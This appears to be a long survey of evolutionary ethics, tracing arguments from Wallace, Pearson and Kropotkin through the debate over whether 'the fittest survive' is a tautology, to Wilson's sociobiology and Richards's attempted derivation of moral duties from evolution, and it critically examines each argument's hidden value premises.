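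Wallace accepted much of Galton's biology but favoured a different policy. In an 1890 article described by Beck, he agreed that people do not inherit the effects of their parents' education, so only selection could improve the human stock. But Galton's scheme seemed to him to aim at perfecting a few people, while he wanted to raise the average, which he thought socialism would do. Every worker would receive the full reward of his work, and both sexes would be educated until the age of 21. Women who did not need a husband's income would then refuse men who were idle, selfish or diseased. Wallace thought this selection would work without officials choosing who should marry. Meanwhile, two American palaeontologists, Alpheus Hyatt and Edward Drinker Cope, were arguing from evolution that women should not have the vote, as the philosopher Michael Ruse (1999) recounts in *Evolutionary Ethics*.

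### Struggle between nations

The statistician Karl Pearson, who chaired Galton's lecture, had applied similar ideas to nations. In November 1900, after Britain's humiliating defeats in the Boer War, he told an audience in Newcastle that training cannot improve a stock. A showman may tame a wolf with food and a whip, but its cubs will be as wild as ever. Getting tame wolves requires breeding from the most docile ones for several generations. Pearson thought that human progress also required selection, most importantly between nations and races, and that groups whose members cared about one another had beaten those whose members did not.

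Pearson derived from this a programme that Sumner would have hated. He argued that a nation competing with others must not leave its workers half fed or let rich fools hold important posts, so the state should limit economic struggle among its own citizens. He also wanted the state to discourage "inferior stocks" from having children and to settle its surplus population on new land, even at the expense of the people already living there. He admitted that the destruction of Native Americans had been terrible, but thought the civilisation that replaced them far outweighed it.

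That last judgement is the bridge premise. It holds only if the winners' achievements can compensate for the deaths of the losers, who get nothing in return. Pearson dismissed sympathy for the losers as the product of novels and poems. Even if struggle had produced everything he admired in civilisation, it would not follow that the victors were entitled to kill for it, or that anyone should do so again.

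In Germany, the zoologist Ernst Haeckel and others argued that the real struggle takes place between groups, and that a nation should therefore build up its military strength. Spencer thought militarism wasteful and a barrier to free trade. In the United States, the sociologist Lester Ward wrote that war had been "the chief and leading condition of human progress". The biologist David Starr Jordan, president of Stanford University, opposed the First World War, arguing that it killed the fittest men while the weaklings stayed at home. *Origins of the myth of social Darwinism* (Leonard, 2009) reports both views.

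Ward and Jordan could both have been right about the effects of the same war. Suppose that strength is heritable and that two nations have 100 men each, of whom 50 are strong in the first and 20 in the second, or 35% overall. The first nation sends its strong men to fight, and ten die. The share of strong men in that nation falls from 50% to 44% (40 of 90), as Jordan feared. But the nation wins, takes its rival's land and doubles to 180 men, of whom 80 are strong, while the rival shrinks to 20 men, of whom four are strong. The share of strong men in the two nations together has risen to 42% (84 of 200). Whether the war improved the stock depends on which population one counts. Biology does not determine which population people should care about, and neither percentage shows whether breeding stronger men is worth a war.

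### Kropotkin and the appeal to cooperation

The Russian anarchist Peter Kropotkin objected to the description of nature on which much of this relied. In *Mutual Aid* (1902), he distinguished a species' struggle against its enemies and a harsh climate from its members' struggle against one another for food, which he thought other writers had greatly exaggerated. In Siberia he had seen many animals survive by facing the cold and their predators together, and he concluded that those with habits of mutual aid were "undoubtedly the fittest". He then traced the same habits through human history and described moral progress as the extension of mutual aid from the tribe to ever larger groups.

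Kropotkin advocated anarchism, a society in which people cooperate voluntarily without a state. His evidence refutes the claim that helping others is contrary to nature. To argue from this to anarchism, he also needs the premises that people ought to extend the habits that have helped species to flourish and that cooperation works best without government. The behaviour of ants and bees is not evidence for the second premise, because insects do not make political decisions.

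Pearson's lecture shows that evidence of cooperation could be used to support opposed programmes. He too thought that sociable groups had survived best and that earlier evolutionists had overemphasized the struggle between individuals. He concluded that nations should strengthen sympathy among their own members in order to defeat their rivals, whereas Kropotkin wanted that sympathy to extend beyond the nation. A wolf pack could illustrate either view, because its members help one another to kill elk.

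The appeal to cooperation is still current. In *Darwinism is not survival of the fittest*, an essay in The Ecologist magazine, Hooper (2026) complains that the phrase has made a ruthlessly competitive world seem natural and the exploitation of nature seem scientifically justified. He answers with examples of symbiosis, a close partnership between species. Orchid seeds carry almost no food and cannot germinate without nutrients from fungi. Peas and beans house bacteria that turn nitrogen from the air into fertiliser. Ants guard aphids from predators and feed on the aphids' sugary secretions.

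Most of the essay corrects the biology. The title overstates the correction, because natural selection also explains partnerships between species. Ants guard the aphids that feed them, so those aphids leave more offspring. Hooper is right that Darwinism gives capitalism no support, but the symbiosis of orchids and fungi isn't the reason. Even if nature were all competition, it would not follow that people should organise their economy the same way. Hooper improves the description of nature but doesn't challenge that inference.

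Hooper ends by advising that people must understand and protect symbiosis if they are to reach a sustainable way of life. Coral reefs, he says, feed over half a billion people, and they depend on a partnership between an animal and an alga. Anyone who wants those people to eat has a reason to protect that partnership. The advice rests on the aim of sustaining life on earth, which Hooper reasonably expects his readers to share, and he uses biology to show how to pursue it. It does not depend on cooperation being good because it is natural, and he stops short of saying that people should cooperate because fungi do.

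### How common was social Darwinism?

Historians usually discuss Sumner and Pearson under the heading of social Darwinism, a label that Richard Hofstadter popularised in *Social Darwinism in American Thought* (1944). Hofstadter thought that Americans saw their own society in the "tooth-and-claw" picture of nature, and that this helped the most powerful among them present competition as good in itself. This individualist reading prevailed until the 1890s. Then, as Americans turned against unrestrained business competition, advocates of imperial expansion applied the language of survival to nations and races. Hofstadter called Darwin's theory "a neutral instrument" and considered Kropotkin's interpretation as logical as Sumner's.

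Robert Bannister challenged this account in a 1979 book. He explained in a new preface to *Social Darwinism* (1988) that he had found defenders of free markets rarely appealed to Darwin, while socialists and other supporters of active government often did. Sumner was a partial exception. He contrasted the fittest with the "unfittest" several times in the early 1880s, but this drew so much criticism that he had stopped by the middle of the decade. Bannister concluded that there had never been a school of social Darwinists and that the term was a label people used against their opponents.

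Leonard adds figures from JSTOR, a database of academic journals. The term "social Darwinism" appears in 11 articles and reviews before 1916, in 49 from 1916 to 1943, and in 4,258 from 1944 to May 2007. JSTOR contains far more material for the last period, but the term's frequency also rose, from about 5 in every 100,000 items to 23 and then to 172. Between the second and third periods, the frequency rose about eightfold, while the raw count rose about ninetyfold. Hodgson, in *Social Darwinism in Anglophone Academic Journals*, reports that the early articles mostly used the term to criticise racism or imperialism, and did not apply it to Spencer or Sumner.

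These counts show when scholars began to use the label, but people can hold an idea before anyone names it. Leonard accepts this, though he also cites research showing that few American businessmen justified their wealth by invoking Darwin. They talked more often about religion, the common good and the self-made man. He thinks Hofstadter condemned free-market economics as social Darwinism but also recorded that many of the reformers who opposed it had supported eugenics, racism or imperialism. Most later readers remembered the condemnation of free-market economics.

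The disagreement is partly about definitions. Bannister counts people as social Darwinists only if they used phrases such as "natural selection" in discussing social policy, or otherwise invoked Darwin's authority. Hofstadter included related biological ideas, and after reading a draft of Bannister's argument he replied that intellectual history "proceeds by more gross distinctions than you are aware of". Hodgson (2025), in *Social Darwinism*, doubts that the term was ever well defined. Bannister and Leonard have the better evidence on the narrower question of whether American capitalists commonly relied on Darwin. Sumner's essay was therefore less typical of its time than textbooks suggest. The programmes were still varied, since Wallace, Pearson and Kropotkin all appealed openly to evolution and none of them defended laissez-faire.

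### Waddington and Julian Huxley on the direction of evolution

Some biologists hoped, like Spencer, to find guidance in the whole course of evolution, but without relying on the struggle for existence or the inheritance of acquired traits. The British embryologist C. H. Waddington tried this in *Science and Ethics* (1942), a volume of debate that grew out of his essay in *Nature*.

Drawing on psychoanalysis, Waddington held that small children absorb their parents' demands and later feel them as obligations. Societies pass on their moral beliefs in this way, and these beliefs affect how the societies develop. He concluded that the function of moral beliefs is to keep human evolution going, and that people can judge them by how well they do this. Biologists could then contribute to ethics by working out which way evolution has been moving. Waddington thought this direction was good on any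 realistic definition of "good".

This argument moves from what moral beliefs do to what they ought to do. Suppose that belief in the divine right of kings helped early states to grow. A subject could accept this and still ask whether he ought to obey the king. The historian Paul Farber notes in *Evolution* (2005) that Waddington argued similarly in *The Ethical Animal* (1960), measuring the good by what furthers human evolution. There, Waddington compared his standard with judging a diet by whether it produces healthy growth. But "healthy" already implies approval, as Moore had pointed out, and so excludes growth such as a tumour's.

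Julian Huxley, a leading biologist, lectured on "Evolutionary Ethics" at Oxford in 1943, fifty years after his grandfather Thomas Henry Huxley had told an audience there that moral progress depends on combating the cosmic process. According to Farber, the younger Huxley argued that evolution has had three stages, cosmic, biological and psychosocial, and saw progress across all of them. In the psychosocial stage, human beings change mainly through culture. In *Evolution: The Modern Synthesis* (1942), he had defined biological progress as increasing control over the environment and independence of it. A lizard grows sluggish in the cold, a mammal keeps its own body warm, and human beings build houses and light fires. He admitted that most lines of descent had not progressed in this way, and that many had ended in narrow specialisation.

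Huxley argued that in human beings evolution had produced creatures that value some experiences for their own sake. In his view, progress now meant greater human fulfilment and the realisation of values with "intrinsic worth", as distinct from usefulness for survival. This, he thought, required a society that respects individual rights, promotes education and the arts, and encourages responsibility.

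Huxley explained the sense of obligation with Sigmund Freud's theory of the superego, an internal authority, formed in early childhood, that restrains aggression through guilt. This might explain why duty feels binding, but guilt doesn't show that an act is wrong, since a child can learn to feel guilty about being left-handed. Huxley therefore needed another argument to show that people ought to promote progress. He said that evolution had taken many directions and that one of them had led to new possibilities and higher values. His bridge premise was that this direction was the most desirable, and he concluded that people's ethical standards should fit it.

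### Which trend counts as progress?

The Cambridge philosopher C. D. Broad, a student of Moore's, reviewed the lecture in the journal Mind in 1944. He denied that the origin of guilt in infancy could show that any act was really obligatory. He also argued that if some experiences are good in themselves, as Huxley believed, knowledge of evolution can at most help people bring them about, but cannot show which experiences these are.

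Like his friend Huxley, the American palaeontologist George Gaylord Simpson believed in evolutionary progress, but he held that people read it into the fossil record by applying their own standards. In *The Meaning of Evolution* (1949), he compared several standards and found that they gave different results. One was increasing complexity, but he doubted that any anatomist could show that a modern human is more complicated than an ostracoderm, an armoured jawless fish that lived about 400 million years ago. He concluded that progress has occurred within evolution but is not its essence.

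Huxley's own definition has this difficulty. Humans have far more control over their surroundings than bacteria do, but some bacteria are more independent of theirs, because they form spores that survive for years without food or water. Ranking these organisms by control therefore gives the opposite order to ranking them by independence. Control may well matter more, but the fossils don't show that. Other trends, such as the loss of eyes in cave fish, are just as real.

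In *Evolutionary Ethics* (1967), the British philosopher Antony Flew raised the same objection to both Waddington and Huxley. Calling a trend progress means saying that its later stages are better, so anyone who selects a trend as progress has already used a standard of value, and the trend cannot supply that standard. Moore had described a similar mistake, treating a piece of history as a law.

Huxley could reply that he never meant to start without values. He might have begun with fulfilment and knowledge, which most people value, and used evolutionary history to show how they became possible and what threatens them. That would be a reasonable project, and Broad's objection would not count against it. But the ethics would then rest on the worth of fulfilment and knowledge, which would be just as great if they had appeared by chance in a world where every other species was getting simpler.

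The politics of the two friends also suggest that the direction of evolution contributed little to their conclusions. Ruse reports that Huxley supported central planning and eugenics in the 1930s, wrote enthusiastically about the Tennessee Valley Authority, a large American public works project, and became the first head of UNESCO. Simpson, writing during the Cold War, distrusted state-run systems and thought that progress depended on individual freedom of choice. They agreed that evolution had produced human intelligence and that people should use it well. They disagreed about what governments should do, and the fossils they both studied had no bearing on that question.

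### Whether disagreement refutes a principle

If competent biologists can argue from evolution both for and against planning, and both for and against war, perhaps evolution gives no definite instruction. Ruse answers this indeterminacy objection by comparing evolution with Christianity. In wartime, Quakers condemn violence and army chaplains urge the troops on to victory, all in the name of the same Saviour, yet most people do not conclude that Christian ethics is false. Utilitarians also disagree about particular taxes because they expect different effects from them. This is no argument against utilitarianism, because a principle can be correct even when people dispute how to apply it.

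This reply succeeds when people share a principle but disagree about the facts. If Ward and Jordan had both wanted to improve the inherited qualities of the same population, better records of casualties and births could have settled their dispute. Sumner and Pearson would still have disagreed even if they had known everything about human evolution, because Sumner wanted individuals to keep what they earned and Pearson wanted the nation to be strong. Christians who argue about war can at least appeal to a command to love their neighbour, which both sides accept as binding, but natural selection contains no command to interpret.

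The objection therefore shows that the instructions came from differing bridge premises, but not that every such premise is vague or false. "People ought to leave as many descendants as possible" is definite, and disputes about how to do so would not count against it. But none of these writers accepted it. Pearson, for example, complained that the feckless and improvident had the largest families in England, whereas this principle implies that they were the people doing their duty.

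## Whether "the fittest survive" is an empty statement, from 1959

Sumner and Pearson disagreed about whom society should favour, but both assumed that biologists had discovered something when they said that the fittest survive. Opponents of Darwin's theory have long denied this. Their objection, the tautology charge, is that "the fittest survive" means only that the survivors survive. The philosopher Burnham (2009), who rejects the charge, sets it out roughly as follows:

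1. According to the theory of evolution, only the fittest organisms survive.
2. The only way to find out which organisms are the fittest is to see which survive.
3. Therefore, according to the theory, only the organisms that survive survive.

Nobody could dispute the last line, but it explains nothing. On this reading, a biologist who says that long-legged wolves outlived the others because they were fitter is saying that they outlived the others because they outlived them. Moore had also taken the phrase to mean the survival of "the fittest to survive", but he still thought that Darwin's theory identified real causes.

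The argument is not valid, because line 2 is about evidence and line 3 depends on what "fittest" means. Dropping a vase may be the only sure way to find out whether it is fragile, but "fragile" does not mean "broken", and many fragile vases are intact. To make the argument valid, the critics need the stronger premise that "fittest" simply means "surviving".

The biologist Waddington, who hoped to judge moral beliefs by whether they furthered evolution, wrote in 1960 that natural selection turns out "on closer inspection to be a tautology". He thought Darwin had stated an inevitable relation that nobody had noticed before, as a mathematician does in proving a theorem, and he did not mean to belittle the theory. In 1968 he described the fittest individuals as those "most effective in leaving gametes to the next generation". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitness* quotes this definition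 as an example of how biologists have strengthened the objection that "the fittest survive" is an empty statement.

### Popper's retraction

The philosopher Karl Popper made famous the charge that "the fittest survive" is empty. He held that a scientific theory must rule out some possible observations, so that people can test it by looking for them. If "the fittest" means "those that survive", the statement rules out nothing. In *Objective Knowledge* (1972), he called evolutionary theory tautological or almost so, because "we have no other criterion of fitness than survival". In his autobiography, published as a book in 1976, he classed Darwinism as a "metaphysical research programme", meaning an untestable framework that suggests testable theories. For example, a biologist who expects selection to explain why a moth is dark will look for predators that overlook dark moths.

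Creationists welcomed this, and in 1981 one of them, Duane Gish, cited Popper to support his claim that creation and evolution were equally religious. Sonleitner (1986), in *What Did Karl Popper Really Say About Evolution?*, replied that Popper had doubted only whether natural selection could be tested, and that he regarded the theory that living species descend from a few simple ancestors as well tested.

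By 1981 Popper had changed his mind about selection too. *Karl Popper on the scientific status of Darwin's theory of evolution* (Matt, 2010) reproduces part of a 1978 *Dialectica* article in which Popper announced a "recantation". He still thought that natural selection worked as a research programme, but he now believed that biologists could formulate it as a testable theory. (According to the Stanford entry, he later considered the theory respectable but untestable, which fits the 1976 book better than the 1978 article.) One testable formulation is that selection for usefulness produced every organ and every kind of behaviour. Popper thought the peacock's tail refuted this. Biologists would now answer that the tail attracts mates and so increases the number of offspring, but other traits have spread by chance, so the claim is still false and therefore can't be a tautology.

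"Selection produced the peacock's tail" may be testable even if "the fittest survive" is empty, so the testability of such claims does not rescue the slogan. In *Survival of the Fittest* (2000), the psychologist Fred Leavitt separated the theory from the slogan by stating it without the word "fitness", in terms close to Lewontin's three conditions. Populations that meet such conditions will come to resemble their more successful members, but only observation can show that a species meets them.

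Leavitt also explained why a defence of the slogan by the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould fails. Gould had suggested in 1977 that biologists can recognise fitness independently of survival, as an engineer recognises a good design. An engineer might, for example, recommend long legs for a cheetah. Leavitt replied that if long-legged cheetahs raised fewer cubs, biologists would suppose that long legs break easily, or that cheetahs prefer mates with ordinary ones, rather than conclude that the fittest leave fewer offspring. Such a result would count against the hypothesis that long legs help cheetahs, but no result could count against the general statement that the fittest survive.

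His other example is a moth that lives in England in light and dark forms. Light moths are hard to see on clean bark, and dark ones replaced them where soot had blackened the trees. If camouflage explains this change, light moths should recover when the air clears. They did after Britain passed clean-air laws, and if they had not, biologists would have had reason to doubt that explanation.

### The unlucky twin

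Leavitt's version measures success by how many offspring individuals actually leave, so it does not distinguish an advantage from good luck. The philosopher Michael Scriven had illustrated this problem in 1959 with a pair of identical twins who are equally healthy and live in the same place. Lightning kills one before he has children, and the other goes on to have three. If fitness is the number of offspring, the survivor was much fitter. But nothing about him made him more likely to live, so it would be a mistake to explain his survival by greater fitness.

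Robert Brandon, in 1978, and Susan Mills and John Beatty, in 1979, proposed a definition that avoids this result. On their view, now called the propensity interpretation, fitness is a disposition to leave offspring in a given environment. Sugar is soluble even if it never dissolves. Similarly, an organism's body and behaviour can dispose it to leave many offspring even if an accident prevents it from leaving any. Unlike solubility, this disposition works only with some probability.

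The simplest measure of the disposition is the expected number of offspring:

fitness = Σ P(n) · n

Here P(n) is the probability that the organism leaves n offspring, and Σ means we add up the products for every possible n. Suppose each twin had a 10% chance of having no children, a 30% chance of one, a 40% chance of two and a 20% chance of three. Each twin's fitness was then 0.1 × 0 + 0.3 × 1 + 0.4 × 2 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.7. The twins were equally fit, although one had no children and the other had three.

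The charge of tautology assumes that "fittest" means "surviving". Under this definition it does not, since a fit organism may die young and an unfit one may survive by luck. "The fittest survive" now means that fitter organisms will probably leave more offspring. This is still not much of a discovery, much as it is no discovery that a coin biased towards heads will probably land heads more often than tails, which follows from what "biased" means. It is a discovery that a particular coin is biased, or that long legs make wolves in a particular forest fitter.

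The philosopher Henry Byerly objected in *Fitness as a function* that a propensity to dissolve "hardly explains dissolving in any interesting sense", and thought that at best it points to an explanation. That is fair, because a chemist wants to know what the water does to the sugar. But pointing to an explanation is still useful. If we say that the long-legged wolves survived because they were fitter, we deny that they were merely lucky, as the surviving twin was, and imply that we should look for the explanation in their legs or some other trait.

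People can also estimate fitness before counting the survivors. Burnham points out that fitness relates an organism's heritable traits to its environment. Conservationists list some species as endangered not only because their numbers have been falling, but also because they know what losing a forest will do to the animals that nest there. Such forecasts can be wrong.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry argues that biologists need this kind of knowledge to tell selection from chance. Suppose earlier counts put the fitness ratio of type A to type B at 7 to 3, but equal numbers of A and B parents then leave equal numbers of offspring. Either this result was due to chance or the earlier estimate was wrong. More counts from the past won't settle which, according to the entry, because chance may have affected those too.

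This is a little too strong, because large numbers do help. If the 7-to-3 estimate is right and there are only ten offspring, an even split will happen about 10% of the time. With a thousand offspring, an even split would be almost impossible. But large numbers cannot show what caused a difference. A flood in the valley where most of the Bs happened to live would also leave many more As than Bs, even if both types swam equally well. To rule that out, someone has to study how each type copes with its surroundings.

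### When the average misleads

The expected number of offspring turned out to be an imperfect measure of fitness. Suppose each member of type X breeds once, leaves two offspring whether the year is good or bad, and then dies. Each member of type Y also breeds once, but leaves one offspring in a bad year and three in a good year, and good and bad years are equally common. The expected number for Y is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2, the same as for X. By this measure the two types are equally fit, and neither should gain on the other in the long run.

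X outgrows Y because growth factors multiply from one generation to the next. Over one bad year and one good year, X grows by a factor of 2 × 2 = 4, while Y grows by a factor of 1 × 3 = 3. Y's long-run growth factor is therefore √3 a year, or about 1.73, compared with 2 for X. If each type starts with one individual and five of the next ten years are good, there will be 1,024 Xs and 243 Ys. Brandon gave a similar example in 1990.

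The result depends on all the Ys having their bad years at the same time. If half of them left one offspring and half left three every year, a large population of Ys would double annually and grow about as fast as X.

Counting immediate offspring can also mislead within a single season. A bird may hatch more chicks than it can feed and lose them all, while a neighbour with a smaller brood raises every one. Selection sometimes favours variation when average fitness is low, so variation is not always a disadvantage.

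Brandon's solution was to subtract a correction from the expected number:

fitness = Σ P(n) · n − f(E, σ²)

The correction f depends on the environment, E, and on the variance in offspring number, σ². Its exact form differs from case to case. In the example, f is 0 for X and about 0.27 for Y, the difference between 2 and 1.73.

The Stanford entry objects that this is only a template for a definition. Organisms keep evolving new ways of reproducing, and their competitors evolve ways to counter them, so the list of corrections may never end. The entry adds that choosing the right correction often requires biologists to assume what the theory is supposed to explain, which would bring back the tautology charge. In the example, at least, this problem does not arise, because we can work out the 0.27 from the brood sizes and the weather before seeing which type wins.

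Charles Pence and Grant Ramsey offered a single definition in 2013. They considered every line of descent that an individual might found, and measured how fast these lines can be expected to grow in the long run. Written as a sum, their formula is:

F = exp[ lim (1/t) · Σ Pr(ω) · ln φ(ω, t) ], as t increases without limit

Here ω is a possible line of descent, Pr(ω) is its probability, and φ(ω, t) is the number of descendants in it at time t. The logarithm, ln, turns repeated multiplication into addition, and exp turns the result back into a growth factor. The formula gives X a fitness of 2 and Y a fitness of √3, as it should. It also ranks an organism that is certain to leave one offspring above one with equal chances of leaving none or two. Both leave one offspring on average, but the second organism's line is almost certain to die out eventually.

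This definition has drawbacks too. F is zero if every possible line eventually dies out, so to compare real organisms, biologists have to imagine that suitable conditions last forever. F is also unsuitable for predicting which strain of influenza will spread fastest this winter, because that requires a short-term measure.

### Law, theorem or summary

Philosophers also disagree about what kind of statement the principle of natural selection is. In the Stanford entry's version, the fitter of two organisms is likely to leave more descendants. If fitness is how well an organism's traits solve the problems in its environment, such as finding food in winter, the principle would be an empirical law. An organism could conceivably solve these problems well and still be likely to leave few descendants. But nobody knows how to list the problems or measure how well an organism solves them overall. They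 also seem to count as problems only because they affect how many descendants an organism leaves.

If fitness is a propensity to leave descendants, the principle looks more like a mathematical truth. The philosopher Elliott Sober, in *The Nature of Selection* (1984), distinguished laws about the sources of fitness differences from laws about their consequences. The claim that dark moths survive better on sooty bark is about a source, and only observation can establish it. The formula for p′, a variant's share of the next generation, is about consequences. Once we know how many offspring each variant leaves, the shares follow by arithmetic. On this view, no population can prove the formula false. If one departs from it by more than chance allows, either someone has measured the fitnesses wrongly or an assumption has failed, such as the assumption that offspring take after their parent.

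Sober later argued that a necessary truth of this kind can still help explain events. The arithmetic of compound interest is necessarily true, and it helps explain why an unpaid debt has doubled.

Mohan Matthen and André Ariew defended a third view in 2002. They held that fitness, as it appears in the equations, "is a measure of evolutionary change not a cause". In their view, the causes are events in individual lives, as when a bird eats one moth and misses another, and natural selection is the statistical pattern these events add up to. Similarly, a fall in a town's death rate does not keep anyone in the town alive. Other philosophers, including Millstein and Stephens, reply that selection is a cause that acts on whole populations. One reason to agree with them is that people can change a population by changing the fitness differences within it, as the British did when they reduced the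 soot. Matthen and Ariew could answer that cleaner trees changed the population only by changing what happened to each moth.

Sober accepts part of their case. In *Trait fitness is not a propensity, but fitness variation is*, he points out that two traits that always occur together must have the same fitness, even if only one helps. If all long-legged wolves have dark ears and no others do, the dark-eared wolves survive as often as the long-legged ones, although their ears do nothing to help. A trait's fitness therefore does not measure what the trait contributes.

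Sober (2020), in *Fitness and the Twins*, also denies that evolutionary theory has to settle whether Scriven's twins were equally fit. He argues that the theory is basically about traits. A biologist can find out whether long-legged wolves do better than short-legged ones without knowing whether one wolf was fitter than its brother. If he is right, the twins are a poor reason for adopting the propensity interpretation. Biologists would still have to separate a trait's advantages from the luck of the animals that have it.

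### What an empty principle would endorse

Whichever of these views is correct, the principle of natural selection describes populations, not how people should act. Someone might still turn the slogan into the ethical principle that the fittest ought to survive. What that principle requires would then depend on what "fittest" means.

If "fittest" means "surviving", the principle might require that whoever survives should survive, which will happen whatever anyone does. For example, a doctor might have one dose of a drug and two dying patients, Ann and Ben. She meets this requirement whether she saves Ann, saves Ben, or pours the drug down the sink. Because nobody can violate the requirement, it cannot guide her choice.

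The principle might instead mean that the people who survive are the ones who ought to have survived. Read this way, it is not empty, but it makes every outcome right. Whether the doctor saves Ann or Ben, the one she saves is the one who ought to have survived. If one nation exterminates another, that outcome is right by this principle, and it would also have been right if the victims had won. The principle doesn't help the doctor decide either, because she would have to choose before she could find out who ought to survive.

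Sumner could not have used the principle in either form, because the "survival of the unfittest" he feared would be a contradiction if the fittest were simply those who survive.

If fitness is a propensity to leave descendants, the principle has content. Suppose Ann is 25 and will probably have two children if she recovers, while Ben is 60 and will have no more. The principle now requires the doctor to treat Ann, and treating Ben instead would violate it. Events in nature can also go against the principle, as when lightning kills the fitter of two animals.

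Even so, the doctor has to decide which environment counts and how far ahead to look. The environment matters because a person with diabetes may have a high propensity to leave descendants where there is insulin and a very low one where there is none. The period matters because Y is ahead of X after one good year but behind after a good year and a bad one. Biologists choose the period that suits the prediction they want to make, but a moral principle requires a moral reason for choosing one period over another.

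The doctor may also ask why a patient's expected number of descendants should decide who gets the drug. Pointing out that fitness is a real disposition with measurable effects would not answer her question, since solubility is one too and nobody thinks that sugar ought to dissolve. A utilitarian could give her a better answer, that Ann probably has many more years of enjoyment ahead of her than Ben, but that would be a reason to treat Ann even if she could not have children.

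## Sociobiology and the renewed attempt to derive ethics, 1975–2006

In 1975 the American biologist Edward O. Wilson, a leading expert on ants, published *Sociobiology*, which examined the biological basis of all social behaviour. In the last chapter, on human beings, he raised the possibility that ethics should be "removed temporarily from the hands of the philosophers and biologicized". Biologists would then take charge of ethical questions for a while, including whether a patient's expected number of descendants should decide who gets a drug.

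The chapter caused an uproar. Many people associated evolutionary ethics with eugenics and war, as Michael Klenk recounts in a textbook chapter. Protesters shouted Wilson down, and at a 1978 conference one of them emptied a can of water over him. Philosophers were mostly disdainful. In *The Expanding Circle*, the philosopher Peter Singer (1981) called the idea that biology could replace moral philosophy a "takeover bid".

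Wilson argued that when philosophers consult their intuitions about good and evil, they are consulting emotions such as guilt and love, which come from the hypothalamus and the limbic system. Natural selection produced those parts of the brain, he reasoned, so anyone who wants to explain ethics has to study natural selection. That is a reasonable way to explain why people feel guilty but, like Julian Huxley's appeal to the superego, it can't show whether they have done wrong.

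### The new biology of altruism

Wilson had better biology to work with than earlier writers on evolutionary ethics. Darwin had been unable to explain fully how self-sacrifice could spread within a tribe, and T. H. Huxley had only pointed towards the family as an answer. In 1964 the British biologist W. D. Hamilton worked the answer out. A gene that makes its bearer help a relative can spread, even at a cost to the bearer, if

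r · b > c

Here c is the number of offspring the helper gives up, b is the number of extra offspring the relative gains, and r measures how closely the two are related, which is 1/2 for full siblings and 1/8 for first cousins. Suppose a woman has one fewer child because she helps her brother, and he raises three more as a result. Since 1/2 × 3 is 1.5, which is greater than 1, a gene for such help tends to spread. If she did the same for a cousin, 1/8 × 3 would be only 0.375, and the gene would tend to disappear.

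Biologists also found ways that helping could spread among unrelated animals. An animal may gain by helping another that later returns the favour. Groups of helpers may also do better than groups of selfish animals, a process called group selection, which was the most controversial.

All of these theories concern biological altruism, which means raising another's reproductive success while lowering one's own. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes it from psychological altruism, which means caring about others and helping them for their own sake. A worker ant can be a biological altruist without caring about anything, while a man who lovingly raises his own children is a psychological altruist even though he may also be increasing his own reproductive success.

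Hamilton's rule also does not establish moral duties. It explains why people might find it natural to do more for a brother than for a cousin, but it does not show that they owe a brother exactly four times as much.

### The survival of the gene pool

In *On Human Nature* (1978), Wilson went beyond explanation and proposed that people should consider the survival of a common pool of human genes over generations as a "cardinal value".

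His reason for choosing the pool rather than the family was that sexual reproduction breaks families up. A child gets half of its DNA from each parent. A grandchild gets about a quarter from each grandparent, and after ten generations the average contribution of a single ancestor is 1/1,024. Anyone who hopes to live on through a line of descent will soon be a negligible part of it. Wilson thought that people who understood this would see that their genetic future lay with the species. The argument runs:

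1. The DNA of each person comes from many ancestors and will be scattered among many descendants, if there are any.
2. Therefore people ought to ensure that the common pool of human genes survives.

The missing bridge premise is that people ought to secure the survival of their genes. Without it, one could just as easily draw the opposite conclusion from the first line. For example, a duke who cared about his bloodline might learn that his descendants in 2300 will be hardly more his than anyone else's, and decide that bloodlines were never worth caring about.

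Wilson used a similar premise in defending wild species. As Ruse describes the argument, human beings evolved together with the rest of the living world and would die without it, so people must preserve biodiversity to preserve the human species. That is good practical advice for anyone who wants the species to last. But Ruse adds that Wilson took the aim of preserving the species as "justified by the fact of evolution". That step needs an argument, since evolution has also included the extinction of most species that ever lived.

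Most people will accept the aim because they would think it terrible if humanity died out, but they needn't be thinking about genes. A grandmother who hopes there will be people in 500 years probably hopes that they will enjoy music and fall in love. Wilson's value doesn't come from biology if it means only this. If it means that the genes matter in their own right, it can require things that few people would accept. For example, if a plague left a hundred survivors and none of the women wanted children, someone who ranked the survival of the gene pool above everything else would have to approve of forcing them to have children.

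Wilson had an answer, because he also listed genetic diversity and universal human rights among his primary values. He expected people to insist on rights because they are mammals, whose societies are compromises between individuals pursuing their own reproduction, and because inequality endangers those who benefit from it. At best, this predicts that people will demand rights. It doesn't explain why the plague's survivors should respect them when the gene pool is at stake, and biology provides no way to decide which of the two values should give way.

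The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy also raises the practical objection that nobody can tell which actions will meet any standard of long-term survival. The inventors of nitrogen fertiliser helped to feed billions of people, but they also helped to manufacture explosives. Utilitarians have trouble with remote consequences too, but they can at least measure immediate benefits, such as the number of people fed.

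### Richards's derivation

Robert Richards, a historian and philosopher of science at the University of Chicago, made the most careful attempt in this period to derive an "ought" from evolution in "A Defense of Evolutionary Ethics," published in *Biology and Philosophy* in 1986. In the abstract, which PhilPeople reproduces in part, he noted that critics had most often accused earlier systems of evolutionary ethics of committing the naturalistic fallacy. Richards admitted that he was deriving values from facts but denied that this was a fallacy.

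Richards partly disagreed with Wilson's biology. Wilson treated the expectation of some return as central to human altruism, and supposed that even Mother Teresa was acting for a reward in heaven. Richards thought that a mixture of kin selection and group selection had given people a concern for the good of their community that was not disguised self-interest. He asked readers to grant this for the sake of argument, because he wanted to show that if the biology was right, moral conclusions followed from it.

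In his main argument, reconstructed here with the help of his rejoinder to critics, he reasoned as follows:

1. Evolution has formed human beings to care about the community's welfare, to help others at some cost to themselves, and to approve of those who do so.
2. Acting from such concern is what people mean by acting morally.
3. Therefore human beings are, by their constitution, moral beings.
4. Whatever is fundamentally of a certain kind ought to act in the way characteristic of that kind.
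5. Therefore human beings ought to act for the good of the community.

To defend the move to the last line, Richards pointed out that people often derive an "ought" from facts about what he called a structured context. For example, someone who sees lightning flash nearby may say that thunder ought to follow. The facts about storms are enough to justify this "ought", which isn't a command. Richards held that human evolution also supplies a structured context, and that the resulting "ought" is moral because it concerns acting for the community's good, which is moral behaviour.

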